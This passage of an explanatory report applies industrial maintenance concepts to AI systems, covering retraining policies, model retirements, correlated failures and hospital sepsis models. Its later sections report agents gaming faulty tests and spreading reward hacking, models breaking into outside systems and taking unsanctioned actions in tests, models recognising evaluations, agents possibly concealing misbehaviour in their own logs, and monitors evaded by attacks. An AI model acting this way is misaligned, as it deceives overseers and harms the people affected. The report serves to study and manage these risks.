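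- **Risk.** If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that costs $400,000, the expected cost of a fault is $20,000. This doubles *K*, and the best interval lengthens to about 28 days.

Better testing before release can therefore justify more frequent retraining, if it reduces the risk by more than it costs.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, drop the assumption of a straight line. They add the cost of retraining to the cost of wrong predictions over a fixed number of periods, *n*, and prove a limit on how many retrainings the cheapest plan can contain:

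*r ≤ n − √(α/L)*

Here *α* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. *L* is the most the error rate could change if the training data were one period newer. Suppose a bank makes 2,000 predictions a month, each mistake costs $10 and retraining costs $20,000. Then *α* is 1. If *L* is one percentage point, the bank should retrain at most 12 − √100 = 2 times in a year.

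This limit is generous. A single retraining in the sixth month would lower the bank's error rate by at most six points for seven months, saving up to $8,400, so no retraining would pay for itself here. The calculation is still useful because it needs only rough figures and can show early on that a retraining schedule isn't worth discussing.

### When a better part makes a worse system

The formula assumes that retraining removes the losses, which is doubtful in a system with several models. Wang and Machida's *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* describes two cases in which a better component gave a worse result.

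In one system, a first model estimated distances from a car's two cameras, and a second used the estimates to locate other cars. Wang and Machida trained the first model in a new way, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But the improvement was at close range, and the error beyond 20 metres rose from 1.42 to 1.50. Most cars are farther away, so the second model's score for locating them in three dimensions fell from 44.75 to 42.62, even though it was retrained on the new estimates.

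In the other case, a better language model supplied features to a program that sorted social-media posts by topic. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.1% overall, and from 91.7% to 86.0% on posts about crime. An operator would normally retrain the same model on newer data, but Wang and Machida changed the training objective in the first case and the type of model in the second. Their results show that the effect can occur, but not how often routine retraining causes it.

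Wang and Machida then compared two policies mathematically. A *progressive* policy retrains the first model whenever that model falls below its own standard, even if the final output is still good enough. A *conservative* policy retrains only after the final output fails. They judged each policy by *availability*, the share of time in which the output meets its standard, and *continuity*, the average time between failures. A service that runs for ten days and then fails for an hour has an availability of 99.6%. One that runs for 100 days and then fails for two days has an availability of only 98%, but it runs ten times as long before failing.

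In most settings, the progressive policy gave higher availability and the conservative policy gave longer continuity. The conservative policy was better on both measures when retraining the first model nearly always harmed the final output. Wang and Machida recommend aiming for availability in software that predicts machine breakdowns, and for continuity in patient care.

The rates in this analysis are assumptions, and the model has only two components and ignores the cost of computing. The airline can still use the distinction. If its document search scores slightly worse than last month but 98.5% of refund answers are still right, the conservative choice is to leave the search alone. That choice is safer if the airline measures its answers well enough to notice when they fail.

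### Schedules against alarms

The largest recent comparison favours retraining at equal intervals. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations in which a simple classifier received a stream of cases and the rule for the correct answers changed halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual or recurring (the old and new rules alternated). Each policy could retrain the model 5, 10 or 20 times. One retrained at equal intervals, another when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third when a statistical test called ADWIN detected a change in the errors. The table gives each policy's average accuracy on artificial data after the change.

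| When the model was retrained | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At equal intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detected a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also had the best average on two real datasets, one of network attacks and one of loan defaults. The alarms did better only when the change kept recurring, and that lead could be due to chance.

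The alarms did poorly in a simulation that capped the number of retrainings, which limits what the results prove. One alarm had a threshold of 27% errors, and the normal rate was about 24%, so ordinary variation set it off. With quick retraining, this policy used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and had none left afterwards. When Dasari made retraining slower, the policy's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49% to 72%, because it used up its allowance more slowly. ADWIN retrained too rarely, leaving 70% of its allowance unused under gradual change. Outside the simulation, a company with a sudden problem would probably pay for one more retraining.

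Dasari also found that scheduled retrainings can be skipped if the interval between them is too short. A new retraining could not begin until the last one had finished and its model was in service. When that took 520 steps and the interval was 500, every other retraining was skipped, so only 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place. Anyone with a schedule can check for this by comparing the interval with the time it takes to retrain and deploy a model.

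The choice among these policies made little difference if the model also learned a little from every case. In 54 comparisons, no policy differed from another, or from never retraining, by a margin Dasari considered practically significant. This result applies to a simple model that receives the right answer immediately after each prediction. The airline, however, may wait weeks to learn the outcome of a disputed refund, and an assistant that changed after every conversation would never match the configuration staff had tested.

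When answers arrive late, a more careful trigger for retraining may work better than a fixed schedule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tests a program that uses signs of drift, recent performance and the cost of running the update to learn when to update a model. The program outperformed a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. Regol and colleagues reached a compatible result with a method that forecasts the accuracy of the current model and its possible successors. It beat existing methods on seven datasets. Methods that retrained at every detected shift updated the model much too often when retraining was expensive.

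A common weakness of retraining policies is that an alarm leads directly to retraining. An alarm shows that something has changed, but the decision to retrain also depends on how much better a new model would be and what it would cost. If accuracy declines steadily and the operator has no tested forecasting method, retraining on a schedule is a reasonable default, with alarms used to prompt investigation. Dasari suggests combining scheduled and triggered retraining but has not tested this.

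### When the developer retires the model

A company that rents a model may have to replace it even if it works perfectly. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given 61 days, and requests to it have failed since it was retired on 30 November 2026. Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock may set different dates for the same model.

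OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down for business customers three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the short notice in its list of retirements. A user of its developer forum complained in the title of a post about a shutdown "without required notice".

Many software projects miss these deadlines. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined nearly 4,000 code changes on GitHub that mentioned models or services that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have shut down. After correcting for changes that were not real replacements, Kim estimated that 82% of replacements came after the shutdown date. A late replacement did not always mean that an application had broken. Of the late replacements that two reviewers checked by hand, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were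 planned changes with no mention of a breakdown, and 14% only tidied lists of models.

Longer notice seems to help projects make changes before a shutdown. Only 14% of the changes for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, came after the shutdown, compared with 79% to 97% for Claude models with about 60 days' notice. But 97% of the changes for one OpenAI preview model were also late despite six months' notice, so the length of notice does not fully explain the delays. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones.

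Some of the failures produced no visible error. In an application that identified dog breeds, the code turned the retired model's error into an answer and labeled every dog a golden retriever. The airline can avoid this by making its software report such errors. It can also have a program check its model's name against the developer's list of shutdown dates every day.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a more orderly replacement at Verint, which makes customer service software. One of its products answers questions from call-centre staff in 5.3 million chats a month. The product used Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired, and 11 possible replacements met Verint's rules on privacy, licensing and cost.

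Two candidates could not reliably produce the format that Verint's software reads. There was no convincing evidence that three others were as accurate as the old model, and another was too slow. Of the remaining five, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best estimated accuracy, but it cost more and was unavailable in some regions. Verint chose the cheaper Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for questions that involved files.

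The comparison relied on an automated grader, and people first checked how often it was right. On Verint's own questions, it accepted 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If it accepts a share *s* of a model's answers, the estimated share that is truly correct is

*(s − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375)*

A rise in the grader's score from 80% to 85% therefore means a rise in accuracy from about 80% to 90%. Casey and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-32B was 9.8 percentage points more accurate than the old model on Verint's questions, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the two error rates, which came from few examples. These results predate the switch, so they don't measure accuracy in service.

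Verint's old prompt worked well with the new models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search company Tursio had more trouble. Its prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview and 98% with GPT-4.1, which followed instructions more literally and inferred less. Rewriting the prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Because the rewrites were meant to fix known failures, Tursio also built a separate set of 110 questions for testing future replacement models.

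A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on some questions. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 900 public test questions, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points. The newer model was reliably better on 17% of the questions but reliably worse on 6%. Xu and Wu had chosen tests on which these models were inconsistent, so both percentages would probably be smaller for routine refund questions. Even so, the airline should compare the old and new models question by question, with several attempts at each, and check most carefully the answers that refuse a refund.

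### Withdrawal and return to service

Turning the assistant off stops its mistakes but leaves staff to handle its conversations. Suppose it handles 2,000 refund conversations a day and gives 100 wrong answers, and that having a person handle a conversation costs $6. Passing all 2,000 to staff would cost $12,000 a day, so on cost alone, withdrawal makes sense only if the average wrong answer does more than $120 of harm. The 2,000 conversations would also far exceed the staff's limit of 300 a day.

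A partial withdrawal is often better. In a normal week, the airline could send the 100 daily questions about strikes to staff and leave the rest to the assistant. During a strike there would be 800 a day, so the assistant might instead quote the rules and take the customer's details without deciding the claim. If the harm filter is down and the assistant could give dangerous advice, the airline should stop the replies until the filter works, regardless of how the costs compare.

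People may also depend on a model in ways its operator has not noticed. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it because some paying users said they needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving 15 days' notice of the date.

Before a withdrawn system returns to use, someone has to show that the repair works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after failures that the company's tests had missed. It then built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access under monitoring.

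The airline can follow the same order. It should first run any new test on the faulty version, because a test that the faulty version passes cannot show that the fault is gone. The repaired version then has to pass both the new test and the older ones, since the repair may have broken something else. If it passes them all, the airline can release it gradually, with enough staff on duty to take the conversations back if it fails again.

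## Which assumptions of industrial maintenance do not hold for AI?

Maintenance engineers base their calculations on five assumptions, all of which can fail for an AI system. A mechanic who returns a repaired pump to service can assume that the fault was probably in that pump alone, that an hour meter shows how long the pump ran before it failed, and that the pump will be the same next month apart from a little wear. The mechanic can also assume that the water does not seek out the weakest seal, and that the bearings vibrate in the same way whether or not a technician is measuring them.

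### One fault in every copy

Pumps of the same design share design flaws, but they wear out at different rates, so an airport with 1,000 pumps needs spares for only a few at a time. Copies of a model have identical weights, so if one copy fails on a question, the others usually will too.

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI assistants, each assistant is out of order on 1% of days, and an agency has enough staff to stand in for 25 companies. On average, ten assistants are down each day. If they fail independently, more than 25 will be down on the same day less than once in a century, so the agency will almost never run short. If every failure comes from a model that all the companies rent, all 1,000 assistants will be down together about once every 100 days and none will be down on the other days. The agency will be overwhelmed each time the model fails.

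Most real systems have both kinds of failure. Let *p* be the probability that a unit is down and *β* the share of its failures that come from a common cause. The probability that all *n* units are down together is then approximately

*βp + ((1 − β)p)^n*

For 1,000 assistants, the last term is practically zero, which leaves *βp*. Even if one failure in ten has a common cause, all the assistants will be down together on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years.

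Industrial engineers reduce the risk of a machine and its backup failing together by using different types of equipment, such as a diesel standby for an electric pump. An operator can likewise keep a second model from another developer, but this gives less protection than might be expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation comes from unpredictable outcomes rather than shared flaws. If three models each give a strike a 30% chance and the strike happens, all three forecasts are 70 points too low, even if none of the models is flawed.

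*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more telling measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that models from different providers do this more often than chance would predict, so counting providers overstates how different the models are. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that errors become more alike as models become more capable, which would make using different models a weaker remedy over time.

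The airline can measure the overlap by putting 1,000 past refund questions to both models and counting those that both get wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how well training can produce accurate models that are rarely wrong on the same inputs. It also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation yet leave everyone worse off. The airline's staff are probably a more independent backup than any second model, but they can handle only 300 refund conversations a day.

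### Mistakes that spread between agents

AI agents that read one another's work can also pass on faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

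Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When a shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating varied greatly by task. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

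These experiments are good, but they address a narrow question. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and four fifths of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Real cases are harder to interpret. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that took up exploits suggested by other agents on a message board, but they were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board.

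Switching off a broken pump stops it from doing further harm, but switching off a cheating agent is not enough if other agents can still read its work. Early warnings helped in Vaid's experiments. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and two after two warnings. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, however, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the cheating from spreading is still unknown.

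### How many failures out of how many tasks?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, the amount of use in which they could have happened. An hour meter records exposure for a pump. Pan and colleagues show why exposure matters using records of self-driving cars on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The failures are disengagements, in which a car leaves self-driving mode, rather than crashes.

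| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000. The rates don't show whose car was safest, since the routes may have differed and a cautious test driver takes over more often. They are more useful for tracking one company over time. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2%, but its monthly counts were so uneven that this could be chance.

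Reports of AI incidents seldom state how many tasks the system carried out. Hong and colleagues found 72 reliability failures in a public database of AI incidents, and 29 of those failures involved deaths or injuries. This 40% share does not apply to AI failures in general, because the database draws mainly on news reports, which rarely cover minor errors such as a wrong answer about a refund.

An incident rate can also mislead, because it depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of one per 120 million. But most of those transcripts came from work in which such a break-in was hardly possible. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts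 of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK's AISI, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off.

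These figures range from one in 120 million to one in five. They involve different models and tasks, but much of the gap comes from differences in what counts as an opportunity to fail. If the airline wants to know how often its assistant wrongly refuses a refund, it should calculate the rate only over conversations in which the customer was owed one.

The fix is mostly better record-keeping. Hong and colleagues suggest measuring an algorithm's use by the number of calls to it instead of by calendar time. Pan and colleagues want each failure record to include the exposure, software version, tools and settings. Until such records exist, they would use incident reports to learn about causes, not to estimate failure rates.

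### Test results that expire

Periodic inspection relies on each result staying informative until the next inspection. This works for a bearing, which usually wears slowly enough that a vibration reading from March is still informative in April. With an AI system, somebody can edit the prompt or add a document and make a test result uninformative within hours.

Suppose the airline tests its assistant every 90 days and changes one of its parts every ten days on average. The configuration that passed the test is then in service for only about a ninth of the time. Most changes do no harm, so the result may remain true for longer. If there are *c* changes a day and a share *q* of them affect the behaviour that the test measured, the probability that the result still holds after *t* days is

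*e^(−cqt)*

With *c* = 0.1, this is 64% at the end of the 90 days if one change in 20 affects the result, and 17% if one in five does. The airline can count its own changes but not the developer's, and it has to guess *q*.

Pan and colleagues propose a *reliability case*, a written argument that the system is fit for its job. It states the intended function, the conditions of use, what counts as a failure, the evidence and its limits, and the events that call for new evidence. For the airline, those events might include a new model version, any edit to the refund instructions, and the first customers from a country with different refund law. The evidence expires when one of these events happens, regardless of when the system was last tested.

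This works less well for an AI agent that saves notes from one task to use in the next, because it may change its own configuration many times a day. Pan and colleagues propose treating each lasting change that a system makes to itself as a repair, with a version number, an independent test, a comparison of failures before and after, and a person's approval if the change is consequential. The principle is right, but an operator that needs 600 test tasks to detect a three-point fall in the success rate cannot run them after every saved note. It would have to limit what the agent may save, or test changes in batches and accept that some will be in use before anyone has checked them.

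### People who look for the weak spot

Industrial maintenance assumes that damage is not deliberate, as when salt water corrodes whatever it touches. This assumption does not hold for AI systems, because people who want something from a system look for inputs that make it fail and tell others what they find.

Suppose the assistant promises an undeserved refund in one of every 1,000 refund conversations, which comes to two a day. A customer then discovers a sentence that always gets such a promise and posts it on a travel forum. If 1% of customers asking for refunds copy it, the assistant will promise about 22 undeserved refunds a day, although the assistant itself has not changed. A program could find such a sentence quickly, since if each new wording has a one in 1,000 chance of working, trying 700 of them gives an even chance of success.

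Engineers use *accelerated testing* to learn about failures before they happen in service. For example, they might run a component hot for several weeks to estimate how long it would last at normal temperature. Pan and colleagues describe three versions for AI: running more tasks, feeding the system altered or hostile inputs, and breaking things around it, such as the tools it uses. In one case, researchers attacked an image classifier with disturbances of set strength and tracked its mistakes as they retrained it.

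Testing a component at high heat is informative because engineers know how heat speeds up wear. No such law relates the attacks in a test to the ones people will try next month, and the choice of attacks can determine the result. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitoring program missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

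An operator should therefore track the failure rate in ordinary use separately from the failure rate when people are trying to cause failures. The operator should record the second rate with a date and a description of the attacks, and bring in new testers from time to time, since a system can easily become good at resisting known attacks without resisting new ones.

### Models that recognise a test

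A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted, but its engineers had written that software on purpose.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. This could make a passed test less informative. For example, if one model in ten had a serious fault, a test exposed the fault 90% of the time, and sound models always passed, a pass would lower the probability of a fault from 10% to 1.1%. If a faulty model also recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever it did, a pass would lower the probability only to 5.8%. If it recognised the test 96% of the time, a pass would lower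 the probability only to 9.7%.

That last figure is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked such suspicion to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

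A model can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

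In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

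Failed tests keep more of their value than passed ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a model that attacked real people during a test and often reasoned, on poor grounds, that they were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks nothing is real. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake in service.

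Because a model may recognise a test, evaluators usually supplement passed tests with other evidence, much as inspectors can measure a car's exhaust on the road. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulations of real use, and audits by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. The aim is a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns that test recognition will become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

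### What survives under new definitions

Pan and colleagues examine which terms in the classical methods engineers have to reinterpret. The table below adapts theirs and adds the industrial examples.

| Method | For a machine | For an AI system | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability over time | The chance that a pump runs for a year | The chance that an assistant does its job over a stated period | The job includes reasoning, searching and using tools |
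| FMEA and failure records | A seized bearing | Faults in connections, memory and conduct | Each report needs a count of tasks |
| Accelerated testing | Running a part hot | Reworded questions, planted errors, hostile content | The meaning of stress |
| Control charts | Vibration readings | Scores and errors over time | Successive readings may depend on one another |
| Models of repeated failures | Breakdowns per 1,000 hours | Failures per mile, task-hour or tool call | The meaning of exposure |
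| Reliability growth | Fewer breakdowns as engineers correct a design | Fewer failures after retraining or tighter permissions | The meaning of repair |
| Reliability case | A written argument that a machine is fit for use | The same, tied to a model, its documents and its tools | How long the evidence lasts |

Exposure is the easiest of the three concepts to apply to AI, because a server can count tool calls as reliably as a meter counts hours. Repair is harder to redefine, because retraining can remove one fault and introduce another. Stress translates least well, because the people applying it choose where to apply it. The table does not cover equipment that behaves differently during an inspection.

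### Is a capable agent still a piece of equipment?

Pan and colleagues believe that the discipline can adapt. Their best argument is that engineers can begin without new statistical methods. Industry already has ways to handle shared causes, modified equipment and uneven counts, but AI operators lack the records to use them on. Pan and colleagues see even a system that improves itself as undergoing many repairs, each of which people can number, test and compare.

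Industrial maintenance assumes that a machine, such as a pump, cannot edit its own maintenance log. This assumption may not hold for an AI agent, which might alter the evidence of what it did if it has enough access. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that operators should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display them as they would any security-critical equipment. Rein thinks that current models are still fairly bad at concealment and notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. AISI's tests suggest that this advantage is shrinking, since several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

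Industrial buyers often inspect a machine on delivery, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose earlier in development. It recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this recommendation because it hopes to do such evaluations itself and also offers monitoring software, but the point about timing holds regardless.

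Pan and colleagues agree with the other side that every consequential action should pass through a check that the agent cannot disable, but the two sides disagree about how far to trust a falling failure count. If an agent can influence its own records, fewer reported violations may mean better behaviour or better concealment, and adjusting for exposure will not show which.

Adapted maintenance methods suit the airline's assistant well because it only writes replies and cannot reach the logs. If the airline gave an agent control of its booking system and the servers that store the logs, it would have to move the logs out of the agent's reach before the agent's failure counts were worth charting.

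## How well do hospitals maintain the AI they have installed?

Hospitals are a useful place to find out whether organisations maintain AI in practice, because their engineers already service ventilators, infusion pumps and scanners, and they use a lot of AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that, of 2,203 hospitals in 2025, about 66% used predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of falling ill, and 77% used generative AI. Hospitals also eventually learn what happened to their patients. They find out when a patient they thought safe needs intensive care, whereas the airline may never hear from a customer whose refund it wrongly refused.

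A hospital can wait up to 30 days to learn whether a model correctly predicted a patient's 30-day survival. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well such a model predicts survival to day five. A decline in those predictions would show up 25 days earlier, but the model could get worse at predicting later deaths without getting worse at predicting survival to day five.

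### A warning system that missed two patients in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of more than half of US hospitals, developed a model that warns staff about patients at risk. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

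In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The model's AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, was 0.63. This means it would give a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

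*From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About 6,900 stays therefore had alerts, and roughly 900 of these, or one in eight, involved sepsis.

A single measurement at one hospital cannot show whether the model had got worse since 2015 or had never worked well there. Results from other hospitals suggest that its accuracy depended greatly on location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

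Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. In RCM terms, the developer and the hospital had given different answers to the first question, which is what the equipment must do and how well.

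### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, right after each had installed it. The old model kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

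| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

In the second row, each site's alert threshold is the score that catches 60% of its sepsis patients. That score was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many of the patients that its own threshold caught. This is strong evidence for testing a model where it will be used, as Moubray recommended for pumps.

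The new model still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis patients at each site.

All four systems now have a baseline, which many of the practitioners in Rao and colleagues' workshops lacked. But the study covers only the first 2 to 18 months of use and does not measure how the model changed during that time. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The old model may work reasonably well at some of these organisations, but they could find that out only by testing it.

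### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A sepsis model is hard to monitor because its warnings are supposed to change what happens to the patient. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without warnings. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital's records would contain if staff ignored the warnings, prevented half of the 80 cases, or prevented nine tenths of them.

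| | Staff ignore warnings | Staff prevent half | Staff prevent nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The model is equally good in all three columns. In the last column, its record looks terrible even though it helps save 72 people from sepsis.

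Retraining on these records can make the apparent decline real. In the last column, the flagged patients have a recorded risk of 4%, compared with 2.5% among the other 800. A model trained on these records would learn that the signs of approaching sepsis add little risk. If staff had prevented 76 of the 80 cases, the recorded risk of flagged patients would be 2%, and the new model would rate them as safer than the other patients. It would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them early, and the sepsis cases would return.

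Doctors' responses to a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, those patients die and the predictions appear correct. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because researchers use those orders to decide who had an infection, a false alarm can be recorded as a correct one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and the old model had already been sending alerts. That is reasonable, but the rates could also have stayed the same because prevented cases offset wrongly recorded ones.

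Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated how much retraining harms the performance of CHARTwatch. Since October 2020, this system has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The researchers used surveys and patient charts to follow 100 consecutive alerts. Staff had expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on an alert when they agreed with it.

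Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining with figures based on these observations. Each round lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but five rounds could lower it by nearly 10%. A hospital that compared each new version only with the previous one might accept them all. The loss would be larger for a model whose warnings prevented more harm. Retraining on the full history of records might reduce the loss, because the oldest records date from before anyone acted on the warnings, but those records may also be out of date.

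### Working out what would have happened

Before retraining the model, Colacci and colleagues tried removing every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate. They conclude that this may help, but the method is crude because it also removes genuine false alarms. In the middle column of the table, it would remove 160 of the 200 flagged patients, although only 40 of those 160 were prevented cases. The other 40 flagged patients all developed sepsis, so the flagged group would appear to have a 100% risk.

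A cleaner method is to hide the model's scores for a random group of patients and track their outcomes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe retraining needs up-to-date records of care without the model, and that most British hospitals lack the digital systems to record which treatments clinicians gave because of a score.

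This method can harm patients. Suppose a hospital treats 20,000 patients a year like those in the example and hides the scores of 5% of them. Of these 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis, and the model would flag about 80 of them without alerting staff. If staff could have prevented half of those 80 cases, hiding the scores would lead to 40 avoidable cases a year. The hospital would learn the share of sepsis cases that the model catches to within about eight percentage points. This is easier to justify for a new model of unknown value than for one that doctors already rely on.

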